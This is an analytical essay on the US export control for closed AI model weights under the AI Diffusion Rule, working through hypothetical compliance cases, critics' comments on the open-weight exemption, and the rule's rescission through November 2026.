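It is less clear whether the clause covered training. Suppose an approved operator in Brazil wanted to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish it on completion. Until release, the weights would be unpublished and covered by the entry, so the training would appear to break the guidelines. BIS wrote only of publication, and it intended the guidelines to keep the largest training runs in allied countries. The more natural reading is therefore that developers could publish very large models but were limited in where they could train them. The operator could still argue that a ban on training prevents publication as effectively as a ban on posting.

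### Four invented cases

In the following cases BIS is enforcing the rule, and a developer could match the best open model with 8 × 10^25 operations.

A US company has trained the closed trillion-weight model described above with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is controlled because this total exceeds both 10^26 and R, and the company has not published the weights. Under License Exception AIA, the company can store a copy in its own secure data centre in Brazil or send one to a German carmaker with suitable storage. If a bank in Kenya wanted a copy, BIS would presumably refuse a licence, but the bank could still buy access to the model over the internet.

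Six months later, a competitor publishes the weights of a stronger model. The Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute estimate that matching it with published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations. R rises to that figure. The closed model used 2 × 10^26 operations, so Note 2 now excludes it. The company can send the weights to the Kenyan bank without the licence that 4E091 had required, although it has not changed the model. The EAR's catch-all controls still apply to the unpublished weights. If the company had trained the model with 3.5 × 10^26 operations, it would still need a licence.

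Next, a US drug company downloads the competitor's open model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and adds 9 × 10^25 operations of training on its own laboratory data. It keeps the new weights private. The allowance for derived models is the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of R (7.5 × 10^25), so the company has exceeded it. The total of 3.9 × 10^26 is also above 10^26 and R. The model is therefore controlled, and the company needs a licence or the exception to share the weights with a foreign research partner.

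The drug company could have avoided this by stopping at 7 × 10^25 operations, or it could free the model from the controls now by publishing it. It could also have published a version after 7 × 10^25 operations and trained a private version from there. Note 1 would seem to let it start counting again from the published version, but BIS did not say whether it would accept this.

In the last case, a company in Abu Dhabi trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations on listed US chips. Abu Dhabi is outside the allied countries but not under a US arms embargo. Although the company is foreign and did all the work at home, the foreign direct product rule makes the weights subject to the EAR. The company can run the model in its own data centre, but it needs a licence to send the weights to a branch in Kenya or give them to another firm in Abu Dhabi for hosting. BIS would review both applications with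 a presumption of denial.

The company then posts the weights on a public website, which requires no licence, and the hosting firm and the Kenyan branch can download them like anyone else. If matching the model would take 4 × 10^26 operations with published methods, R rises again, and the US company with the closed model at 3.5 × 10^26 no longer needs a licence under the entry. BIS might still object to how the Abu Dhabi company used its chips. If the company had received them as a validated end user, training the model could have violated the guidelines even though publishing the weights did not.

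### How many operations does a capability need?

The second case depended on an estimate that two government bodies agreed on. R would have been hard to estimate because the number of operations needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve. Matching an open model might take 3 × 10^26 operations when it is released but 1.5 × 10^26 eighteen months later. If R fell accordingly, the closed model at 2 × 10^26 would need a licence again, although neither model had changed.

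BIS anticipated this problem. It ended the main text of Note 2 by saying that, to provide certainty, the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". For a single open model this is clear enough, and R would stay at 3 × 10^26. But the note gives no date for the first estimate. If the government published its guidance a year after the open model's release, it could use the methods known at release or the better ones known when it published, and the two might give very different numbers.

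A newer open model can make Note 2 harder to apply. If a developer published a better model along with training methods so efficient that anyone could match it with 8 × 10^25 operations, R would fall to 8 × 10^25, because Note 2, read literally, sets R by the best published model. Since that is below 10^26, Note 2 would no longer exclude anything. The company whose closed model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need a licence to export it, even though anyone could download a better model for free.

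The company's lawyer would argue that R should stay at 3 × 10^26, because only better methods had lowered it. This reading fits BIS's reason for the exclusion, that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than a free one. But it works only if an earlier open model had already raised R. If the efficient model were the first strong open release, R would have no earlier, higher value to keep.

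The preamble describes a simpler test, under which BIS would not require a licence for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". That test would have helped the company in either situation. But Note 2 compares numbers of operations, and a closed model's own test scores don't affect the comparison.

The choice of benchmarks could also determine whether a closed model was controlled. BIS did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them, and it used "average" in section 748.3(f) but "aggregate" in Note 2. For example, one open model might be better at mathematics and another at biology. If matching the first took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and matching the second took 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be controlled or not depending on which tests carried more weight.

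The most serious difficulty for national security is that Note 2 could exclude closed models stronger than any open model. The estimate of R assumes published methods, but closed developers, as BIS acknowledged, had better private ones. If R is 3 × 10^26 operations and a closed developer's methods are twice as efficient as the published ones, a model it trains with 2.5 × 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^26 by published methods. It would be stronger than any open model, yet Note 2 would exclude it. Because R could not fall, the problem would grow as private methods improved. With methods four times as efficient as those behind the estimate, the developer could reach the equivalent of 10^27 operations using 2.5 × 10^26 and still export the weights without a licence under 4E091.

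## Criticism of the exemption and the replies to it

In early 2025, most critics of the AI Diffusion Rule objected to its limits on chips. BIS had given almost every country outside the allied and arms-embargoed groups the same quota of computing power. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the quota at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that India and Luxembourg had the same quota and that Poland, a NATO member, was left off the list of allies. A critique from Brookings, another think tank, mentioned the control on weights but went on to discuss chips instead.

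Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" and accused the government of trying to control how American companies design and market chips, systems "and even software". It did not mention model weights or open models.

### The public comments

According to the Federal Register, BIS had received 67 comments on the rule by mid-May 2025. Six that the commenters also published themselves were evenly split on the general approach. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risks, supported it in general terms. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* favoured a "strong, streamlined successor".

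The critics were the chip industry's association, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, and Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester who wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security on his own behalf. The association focused on chips and quotas. The other five discussed models.

| Comment | On controlling models | On open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
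| Anthropic | Wants export restrictions on "certain model weights" | Does not discuss them |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Wants key models stored abroad protected from theft | Not among its three stated objectives |
| MIRI | Stresses the growing importance of securing weights | Wants BIS to change how it defines controlled models in relation to them |
| Cato Institute | Opposes limits on the spread of American models | Objects to BIS's promise to monitor them |
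| Kanan | Rejects the threshold of 10^26 operations | Does not discuss them |

Six comments are too few to show how the other 61 divide. But even among these six, supporters of the rule did not necessarily want to control published weights, and opponents often objected for reasons unrelated to those weights.

### Whether the exemption defeats the control

Under the rule, the developer of a very large closed model needed a licence to send the weights to a bank in Kenya, but not to publish them for the whole world, including China's military. Some critics call this the open-weight paradox. They argue that if the weights are too dangerous for the bank, it makes no sense to let the developer give them to everybody.

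Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, came close to this position. Shortly before BIS released the rule, the group asked only for limits on chips and closed weights, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*. After the release, its president, Brad Carson, praised the rule but said there was "still work left to do" on open models.

Carson also said that the United States would not send the blueprints of its best missiles to countries that work with China, and should not send them the blueprints of its best AI either. This comparison is a stronger argument against the exemption than against any other part of the rule, because the government would be very unlikely to let a missile contractor put its blueprints online. But missile blueprints have few civilian uses, whereas BIS thought open weights had many. It exempted them for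 that reason, and because it did not think the dangers of the best open models yet outweighed the benefits.

Critics also worry that rivals can build on published models. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) lists among the arguments for tighter controls that adversaries could fine-tune American models for malicious ends. By 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military had already adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a system for answering military questions. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China. The worry is therefore well founded, but extending the rule to open weights at the same threshold would not have helped, because training a model of that size takes well under one percent of the threshold of 10^26 operations.

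The design of BIS's rule suggests a reply to both complaints, which is that BIS was right to guard only capabilities that were not yet public. A foreign buyer or thief who obtains a closed model gains only the capabilities that the best open-weight model lacks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the theft of weights as a "compute shortcut", because the thief gets a trained model without needing the chips to train it. Published weights give everyone the same shortcut, and requiring a licence for later copies would not remove it.

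The reply works as long as the developers of the strongest models want to keep them secret. Most do, because they have spent a great deal on training and earn it back by selling access. The licence requirement then reinforces the company's own secrecy and adds a check on foreign recipients and how they store their copies.

This reply fails when the developer of the strongest model decides to publish it. Until then the capability is not public, so by the reply's logic BIS should protect it, yet BIS has no say in the decision. Trade-secret law also lets an owner reveal a secret that others may not steal, but it exists to serve the owner. BIS wrote the rule for national security, which a company need not consider when deciding whether to publish.

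The reply is also a weak defense of the provision for derived models. A company that downloads an open model and trains it further on private data may produce a capability that nobody has published. BIS's allowance for such training was, even at its lowest, about two-thirds of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Adapting a model to military questions takes far less. The catch-all controls would still have covered an American company that sent such a model to a military user in China, but the new control on weights would not.

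Even some supporters of the rule saw weaknesses in how it protected secret weights. *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) records a discussion from the week BIS released the rule. Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, and Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, mostly defended the rule. But Heim pointed out that moving something within the United States is not an export. BIS could therefore set security conditions for weights in a Brazilian data centre but not for the same weights in Texas, although most of the leading models are trained and run in the United States. Heim expected weights to be stolen over the network more often than by physical break-in, so the data centre's location would give little protection.

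Egan's main worry was enforcement. BIS was reportedly short of money and struggling with its existing work, and the rule gave it far more to do. A shipment of chips passes through a port, but an employee can copy a file of weights without anyone outside the company noticing. The control would therefore have depended heavily on developers policing themselves.

### The case against controlling any weights

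Mittelsteadt objected from the opposite side. His comment for the Cato Institute treats the spread of American models as a resource, because users worldwide generate revenue and data that developers can use for research. The industry needs the revenue because investors had pledged about $1 trillion for AI over the next four years. Any barrier to the spread of models would reduce both, and he thought DeepSeek's success had shown that the American lead was not secure.

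Mittelsteadt's argument applies better to chips than to weights. As Heim noted, the rule did not restrict who could use a model over the internet. A Kenyan bank that buys access to a closed model pays the developer and generates usage data. If the bank ran its own copy, the developer might still collect a fee but would ordinarily see no usage data. Requiring a licence for the copy therefore does little harm to what Mittelsteadt wants to protect. A shortage of chips abroad could do more harm, because the developer needs data centres near its customers to serve them quickly. The argument applies even less well to open weights, because their developers give up both the usage data and most of the direct revenue.

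Mittelsteadt also objected to the exemption itself. BIS had promised to monitor the risks of open-weight models and act if they grew, and he argued that this made the exemption look revocable and so discouraged developers from relying on it.

Companies plan around what they expect an agency to do as well as what it can do, so the promise could affect their decisions even though it gave BIS no new power. BIS could already change its definition of published information. Suppose a company starts a year-long project to train a very large model, planning to publish the weights and sell services built around them. If BIS withdraws the exemption in the tenth month, the company has paid for a model it cannot release as planned, and it may not have a business that can sell access to a closed one. A cautious board might choose a smaller model or keep the weights private from the start.

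It is hard to tell how much this happened. The promise did not deter Meta, the largest American open developer, from releasing two of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, when companies still expected to have to comply with the rule from May. But Meta had begun the work well before January, and outsiders cannot see the projects that companies never started.

Dropping the promise would not have made the exemption permanent, because a later administration could have changed the rule. BIS could have reduced the uncertainty by setting thresholds of concern, as NTIA had recommended. Developers could then have tested a model against them before deciding whether to publish. BIS set none, so developers could not tell how close they were to losing the exemption.

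Heim and Egan thought the rule as a whole made policy more predictable. Earlier, when Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 wanted to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates, officials had negotiated conditions in private for that one deal. Under the rule, a company could read the conditions in a public document, which Egan considered unusual for a national security decision. This is a good defence of the chip provisions but a weaker one of the provisions on weights, because BIS did not publish the reference number that would determine whether a closed model was controlled, or what would make it reconsider the treatment of open models.

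Industry reaction was mixed. Heim mentioned that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident the company could comply with the rule. Heim suspected that the protests were louder than usual because a draft had leaked and because companies saw a chance to influence the incoming Trump administration. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that the exclusion of open-source models was "strange" because it left the restriction on commercially profitable companies. But BIS based the exemption on whether a model's weights were published, not on whether its developer was profitable. Meta is highly profitable and publishes its weights, while an unprofitable start-up with a large enough closed model would have needed a licence. Thurai did identify a real difference in burden between a company that sells access to its model and a competitor that gives its model away.

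Hoefer, a government relations strategist, defended the rule's general balance but wanted BIS to create clear exemptions for research and for open-source development "under defined safeguards". BIS had already exempted published weights without requiring any safeguards. Depending on the safeguards, Hoefer's proposal could have left open developers with less freedom than they had.

The companies' clearest defence of open weights came more than a year later. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter in which 25 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, warned Washington against restricting open models too heavily. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open-weight models with open-source software, which the largest technology companies and the US military now use in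 critical systems. It predicts that people will judge American leadership more by whether the country builds a "strong, open ecosystem" than by any single frontier model.

The letter supports the policy BIS had adopted for published weights, but someone who agrees with all of it can still want a licence requirement for closed weights. Nvidia sells chips that people need to run open models, while Anthropic, which asked BIS to restrict some weights, sells access to closed models. These commercial interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments carefully, but they do not settle whether open models are safe to publish.

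### The pull of Chinese open models

On the day BIS released the rule, the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) warned that countries forced to choose between the United States and China might not choose the United States. CSIS applied this concern to open weights. Publishing the weights of a foreign model trained on American chips freed it from US export law, so CSIS called open-source development an "escape hatch" for countries that wanted to avoid that law. Because China, through DeepSeek and others, was presenting itself as the patron of open models, CSIS feared that these countries would end up in an alternative system of AI technology with China as its de facto leader.

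The argument is that foreign developers might respond to the rule by publishing their models to escape US jurisdiction, and foreign customers might adopt Chinese models because American ones come with conditions.

Few developers could have used the exemption to avoid the controls. Only a model above the threshold needed it, and no such model yet existed. The chip quotas and the limits on training in approved data centres also made one hard to build outside the allied countries. A developer that built one anyway would have had to give up the advantage of keeping it secret. Perhaps a few well-funded companies in the Gulf would have considered doing so. The broader CSIS argument, that governments might fund open models to avoid depending on Washington, does not require any model to reach the threshold.

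The control on weights by itself gave customers even less reason to switch to Chinese models. Those content to use a closed American model over the internet could continue to do so. Those who wanted a private copy, for example to keep medical records in their own country, could rarely get one from a closed developer even without export controls. They would choose among open models, and BIS had restricted American ones like Llama no more than Chinese ones like DeepSeek.

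The Semiconductor Industry Association expected countries with limited access to American chips under the quotas to buy from foreign cloud companies, and it pointed to Alibaba's and Huawei's expansion abroad. A country that built its data centres with Huawei chips might then prefer models that Chinese developers had adapted to those chips.

Heim doubted that China could fill the gap. He estimated that Huawei's best chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's, with worse software, and questioned whether Huawei could make enough chips to export. Epoch AI's database covered about 800 AI models, 250 of them with known hardware, and he found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. A colleague looking for Chinese chips in data centres around the world had not found many either.

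This is strong evidence about chips in January 2025, but it does not apply to open weights. Huawei has to manufacture every chip it exports, whereas DeepSeek can supply many countries with a model by posting the weights once. Users do not need Chinese hardware either, because the model also runs on Nvidia's chips. China could therefore be far behind in chip exports and still provide the models that other countries build on.

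Egan had a different answer when Kevin Frazier, the host, asked about DeepSeek-V3. She was impressed that DeepSeek had trained it with about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for around $6 million. But she said the rule would make little difference to China's efforts, because China already had every incentive to do what it could with open models. She was responding to the charge that the rule would push Chinese companies towards open models. She was more sympathetic to the critics' worry about how everyone else would respond. Countries usually exploit control over a supply chain in private, she said, whereas the United States had publicly told other sovereign states that it would determine the future of AI.

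A country that turned to Chinese models would give up more capability the further those models were behind American ones. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) quoted a senior Biden administration official who put American models 6 to 18 months ahead. A government that resented the quotas might accept models 18 months behind in exchange for independence, and it would give up much less if the gap were 6 months.

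BIS never enforced the rule, so the later success of Chinese open models cannot show that CSIS was right about its effects. No foreign company had to publish a model to escape the licence requirement, and no customer lost access to American weights because of the rule. At most, announcing the rule damaged trust, and that damage is hard to separate from the damage done by tariffs and other trade disputes the same year.

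People also disagree about whether the spread of Chinese open models is a loss for the United States. Huang called them "excellent" in July 2026 and said people should use them, according to Fortune (2026). He did not expect them to outcompete American AI and thought the world needed both open and closed models. If he is right, the objection is much weaker, though a government worried about dependence on China would be unlikely to rely on a chipmaker's judgment.

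### Training operations as a measure of danger

Kanan argued in his comment that BIS was controlling the wrong thing, because more training does not automatically make a model harmful and better methods could soon produce the same abilities with far less computation. He estimated that 10^26 operations would occupy more than 70,000 H100 chips for a month. Mittelsteadt, quoted in Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, likewise said that a lot of training does not by itself make AI "intelligent or risky".

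Kanan also pointed out that developers had begun to improve results by letting a finished model work on a question for longer, which is known as test-time compute. The same weights can therefore perform quite differently depending on how many chips their owner has, but BIS counted only the operations used in training. This applies to published weights too, since a government with a large data centre can get more out of them than a student with a laptop.

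Heim defended the use of computing power on practical grounds. AI needs computation, data and algorithms, and only computation depends on a physical product that a government can control. Larger models trained on more data had so far performed better. Test-time compute also needs chips, and Heim gave the example of the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the highest score had cost more than $20,000 of computation for a single task. These points support controlling chips, but they do not show that the number of training operations identifies the weights worth controlling.

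A better argument for the threshold came from a reader of Hacker News, the technology forum where Kanan had posted his comment. The reader pointed out that training operations can at least be measured, whereas benchmarks lose their value every few months because their questions end up in training data. Little might also be lost if efficiently trained models fell under the limit, since other countries could easily train similar ones.

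On this reading, the threshold measures how hard a model is to reproduce, not directly how dangerous it is. This better explains BIS's decisions. The agency declined to control smaller models partly because foreign developers offered similar ones, and it exempted published models, which nobody needs to reproduce. It also explains why DeepSeek-V3 was so awkward for BIS. If a Chinese company could come close to GPT-4 with so little computation, models above the threshold might soon be easier to match than the agency had assumed.

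This reading is weak because it considers only rival states and large companies. China can afford to train a model for $6 million, so withholding an American equivalent achieves little. But a small terrorist group probably has neither the money nor the engineers to train one, so published weights could give it an ability it could not get otherwise.

MIRI supported the rule but wanted BIS to account for progress in algorithms and for the difference between initial training and other uses of computing power. Kanan wanted to abandon the threshold and instead regulate particular high-risk applications, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical software. This can work when a company sells a product for a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single application. Once its weights are public, the people who download it decide how to use it, often in countries where American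 regulators have no authority.

Developers can also test for dangerous abilities directly. Anthropic told BIS that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had given better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon and made fewer mistakes in critical tasks, though it still made several critical errors in the overall process. Such a result is better evidence of danger than a count of training operations, but it takes longer and costs more to obtain, and a developer can get it only after training the model. The developer of a closed model can still restrict access if the result comes late, whereas the developer of an open model would have to finish the tests before posting the weights, and BIS did not require any tests.

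## The rescission, from the announcement of May 2025 to the legal act of November 2026

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with it. It took another 18 months to remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. In the meantime, the licence requirement for closed weights was still law, but BIS had told its officers not to enforce it.

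### The announcement

BIS published two versions of its release. In the web version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), it wrote that the department had "announced a rescission". The linked PDF, dated a day earlier, used "initiated" instead of "announced". BIS may simply have revised the text. The law firm Akin used "initiated" on 13 May in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and added three days later that BIS had published an updated release.

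The choice of verb mattered because an agency normally repeals a regulation by issuing another one. In May 2025, BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement rule. Commerce later told GAO that it had begun the process of repeal but had taken no final action.

Enforcement changed immediately, when Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, instructed officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

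None of these reasons concerned model weights in particular. The complaint about second-tier countries fits the chip quotas best, although BIS had also favoured allied countries in its control on weights. The complaint about burdens could apply to both, so it is unclear whether the new leadership objected to controlling closed weights or dropped the control because it came in the same rule as the quotas. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) pointed out that the department's new measures did not address every part of the old rule, which had covered closed weights as well as chips.

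### Guidance on training for Chinese companies

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. In one, it warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, and in another it advised them on how to keep American chips from being diverted. The third, on chips used to train AI models, bears most directly on weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in China, the other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. It relied on the catch-all controls, which predate the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a licence requirement may arise when a company has "knowledge" that a model will be used for one of those purposes.

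The warning also covered data centres that never ship a chip to China. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* notes that it applies to training "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries. BIS also threatened to add foreign companies that help with such training to its Entity List, even if they had not broken the regulations. Suppliers need a licence to deal with organisations on that list.

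This was a change of emphasis for BIS. It had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The policy statement did not create a general ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* stresses that the three documents are not regulations but do raise what BIS expects companies to find out. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so not asking questions gives a provider little protection.

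Suppose a data centre in Singapore rents American chips to a Chinese company for training. In January 2025, BIS would have wanted the provider to ask whether training would reach 10^26 operations and whether the customer would export the weights. Under the May guidance, the provider would focus on where the customer is headquartered and how the model is likely to be used, neither of which can be determined from the number of training operations.

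The catch-all controls could apply during training even if the company plans to publish the weights, because publication takes the weights out of the EAR but not the chips that produced them. In practice, it would often be hard to show that the provider knew enough for the controls to apply. The Chinese military can use a general-purpose open model, as anyone can, but that does not prove that the company trained it for military use.

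### The AI Action Plan and the exports order

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which was more supportive of open-weight models than BIS had been in January. The plan presented leading American open models as a national aim. It argued that start-ups could use them without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments could run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside provider, and that they might become global standards. It left the decision to release a model to the developer and said the government should provide a supportive environment.

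The plan also called for the country to export its whole AI "technology stack", meaning "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards", as quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The export controls that the law firm highlights from the plan concern the diversion of computing power and parts for chipmaking equipment, and do not include a licence for weights.

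On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI. The order required the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies would propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign customers. The government would support the selected packages with financing and diplomacy. The companies still had to follow export control law.

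That condition was hard to reconcile with ECCN 4E091. If a package for a Brazilian company included a private copy of a closed model above the threshold, Commerce would have been promoting a transfer still subject to a presumption of denial under its own regulations. The companies could have avoided the problem by offering the model over the internet or by using an open-weight model, which suited the Action Plan and had never needed a licence.

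### The replacement rule that BIS withdrew

BIS's first description of the new regulation was narrower than the May announcement. In the government's spring 2025 agenda of planned regulations, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of what the AI Diffusion Rule had added and to create a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reproduces the entry. The entry did not identify the portions, so BIS could have kept, removed or rewritten 4E091.

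On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews important regulations before publication. The office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the rule. Chemical Facility Security News could not explain the withdrawal but expected a revised version, because the Action Plan was a large part of the administration's agenda.

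By mid-year, BIS planned to complete the formal rescission before the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier. BIS completed it seven weeks after that date.

### GAO's decision of May 2026

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the May announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to disapprove the rule. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress or GAO.

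GAO replied on 12 May 2026, about a year after the announcement, and considered the planned rescission and the order not to enforce separately. The rescission was not yet final, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal a regulation. The order not to enforce was final, and GAO concluded that it was a rule Commerce should have submitted, because it applied to every company covered by the AI Diffusion Rule, governed future conduct, and carried out a new policy.

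Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. Agencies cannot pursue every violation, and GAO had previously accepted several enforcement decisions as internal matters. In one, the Education Department gave student borrowers a year in which missed payments would not count as defaults. The borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accumulating, and the usual penalties were due to return.

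GAO saw a difference because BIS was acting as though the licence requirements no longer existed. Commerce had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its argument that the policy was an internal matter.

Holders of closed weights, like the borrowers, remained under a legal obligation, and in both cases the agency promised not to punish those who failed to meet it. But the Education Department set an end date and told borrowers who could pay that they should, while BIS announced that it meant to abolish the obligation and gave companies no reason to keep meeting it.

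The decision did not force BIS to start enforcing the rule. Congress could have passed a resolution disapproving the non-enforcement policy, but the resolution would have needed the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had still not submitted the announcement or said whether it would.

### What a company with covered weights had to consider

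In July 2025, a US company that emailed a company in São Paulo the weights of a closed model it had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence under the regulations as written, unless an open model was good enough to raise the adjustable threshold above that number. BIS would probably have refused the licence, but under the non-enforcement policy the company could expect BIS to take no action if it sent the weights without one.

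Pillsbury warned that this protection might not last. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so a later administration could in principle pursue the company until July 2030. The firm also thought the company could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement. That defence is strong, and a court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for believing the responsible agency. But the company would be raising it after the government had brought a case, and it offers less certainty than a licence.

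A violation could also affect other companies, because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, store, service or otherwise deal with an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If the São Paulo company had hired an American cloud provider to host its copy of the weights, the provider would have had to consider whether the original email was a violation.

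The law firm Baker McKenzie was less concerned. Its *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes GAO's finding as a procedural irregularity that did not change the position of companies exporting under the earlier regulations. The two firms mostly addressed different questions. Baker McKenzie was right that BIS's conduct had not changed, while Pillsbury was considering what might happen if it did.

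BIS issued further guidance on 31 May 2026, but it covered only chips. Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the shipment was going. The AI Diffusion Rule had folded that requirement into a worldwide one, so exporters asked whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. BIS said it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement still applied because it predated the rule.

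According to Miller & Chevalier, the controls went back to where they had been in December 2024 when BIS stopped enforcing the chip provisions, but there was no entry for weights at that time. By the same reasoning, it seems that BIS was not enforcing 4E091 even for weights sent to a Chinese company, although the catch-all controls still applied and few lawyers would have advised a client to rely on that. In the May 2026 guidance, BIS also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they had obtained without a required licence, but it offered no similar assurance to anyone holding weights.

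A cautious company could have kept its weights in the United States and sold access to the model, sent copies only to recipients in allied countries who met the storage conditions of License Exception AIA, or published the weights. ECCN 4E091 never covered published models, because a note in the regulation itself excluded them, so the uncertainty affected only closed developers and their customers.

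Even specialists sometimes mistook the announcement for the legal act. After the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that the department probably could not have used the control list instead, on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025. But 4E091 was still on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* correctly described it as an entry that BIS was not enforcing, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) likewise referred to a "non-enforcement policy" for the rule.

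### What the November 2026 rule removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the regulation that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication on the 19th. The regulation mainly covers remote access to advanced chips by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. The release does not mention the AI Diffusion Rule or model weights.

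The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the formal rescission last in the regulation's summary and describes the changes as formalising what it had announced in May 2025. The investment writer Michael Gayed went through the amendments one by one. His article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that BIS removed every provision on weights, along with the licence exception for allied countries. Morrison Foerster likewise found that BIS had removed 4E091 and several licence exceptions, but wrote that "most" of the old rule had gone, because BIS kept some of its provisions on chips.

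| Provision of January 2025 | What it did | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, with its notes | Listed the weights of the most heavily trained closed models | Removed |
| Licence requirement for weights in section 742.6 | Required a licence for every foreign destination | Removed |
| Section 734.9(l) | Extended US law to weights trained abroad on listed chips | Removed |
| Definition of "model weights" in part 772 | Said what the control covered | Removed |
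| Red flag 28 | Warned cloud companies that help train controlled models | Removed |
| License Exception AIA | Let exporters send weights and chips to companies from allied countries | Removed |
| Supplement No. 5 to part 740 | Listed the allied countries | Removed |
| License Exception LPP | Allowed small shipments of chips | Removed |
| License Exception ACM | Lets exporters send chips to certain manufacturers | Kept |
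| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips | Extends US law to foreign-made chips, whatever their destination | Kept |
| Worldwide licence requirement for chips | Required a licence for every foreign destination | Replaced with narrower requirements |

Gayed also reports that BIS removed the framework for approving data centres in advance, but this may be too broad. GAO describes the AI Diffusion Rule as an update to an existing authorisation, so BIS could have undone the update without ending the programme. If BIS has removed the limits it added in January 2025 on training in approved data centres, the clause protecting intentional publication no longer has anything to qualify.

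BIS had promised a replacement rule in May 2025. It eventually issued one for chips, but it did not replace the control on model weights. The new licence requirements cover chips, the computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. Training a model on these chips does not make the model chip technology.

US developers of closed models can now send weights to most foreign customers without a licence, though the catch-all controls still apply. Foreign developers gain more. With section 734.9(l) removed, training a large model in France on American chips no longer brings a French company under US law, and the company can give the weights to another French company without US permission.

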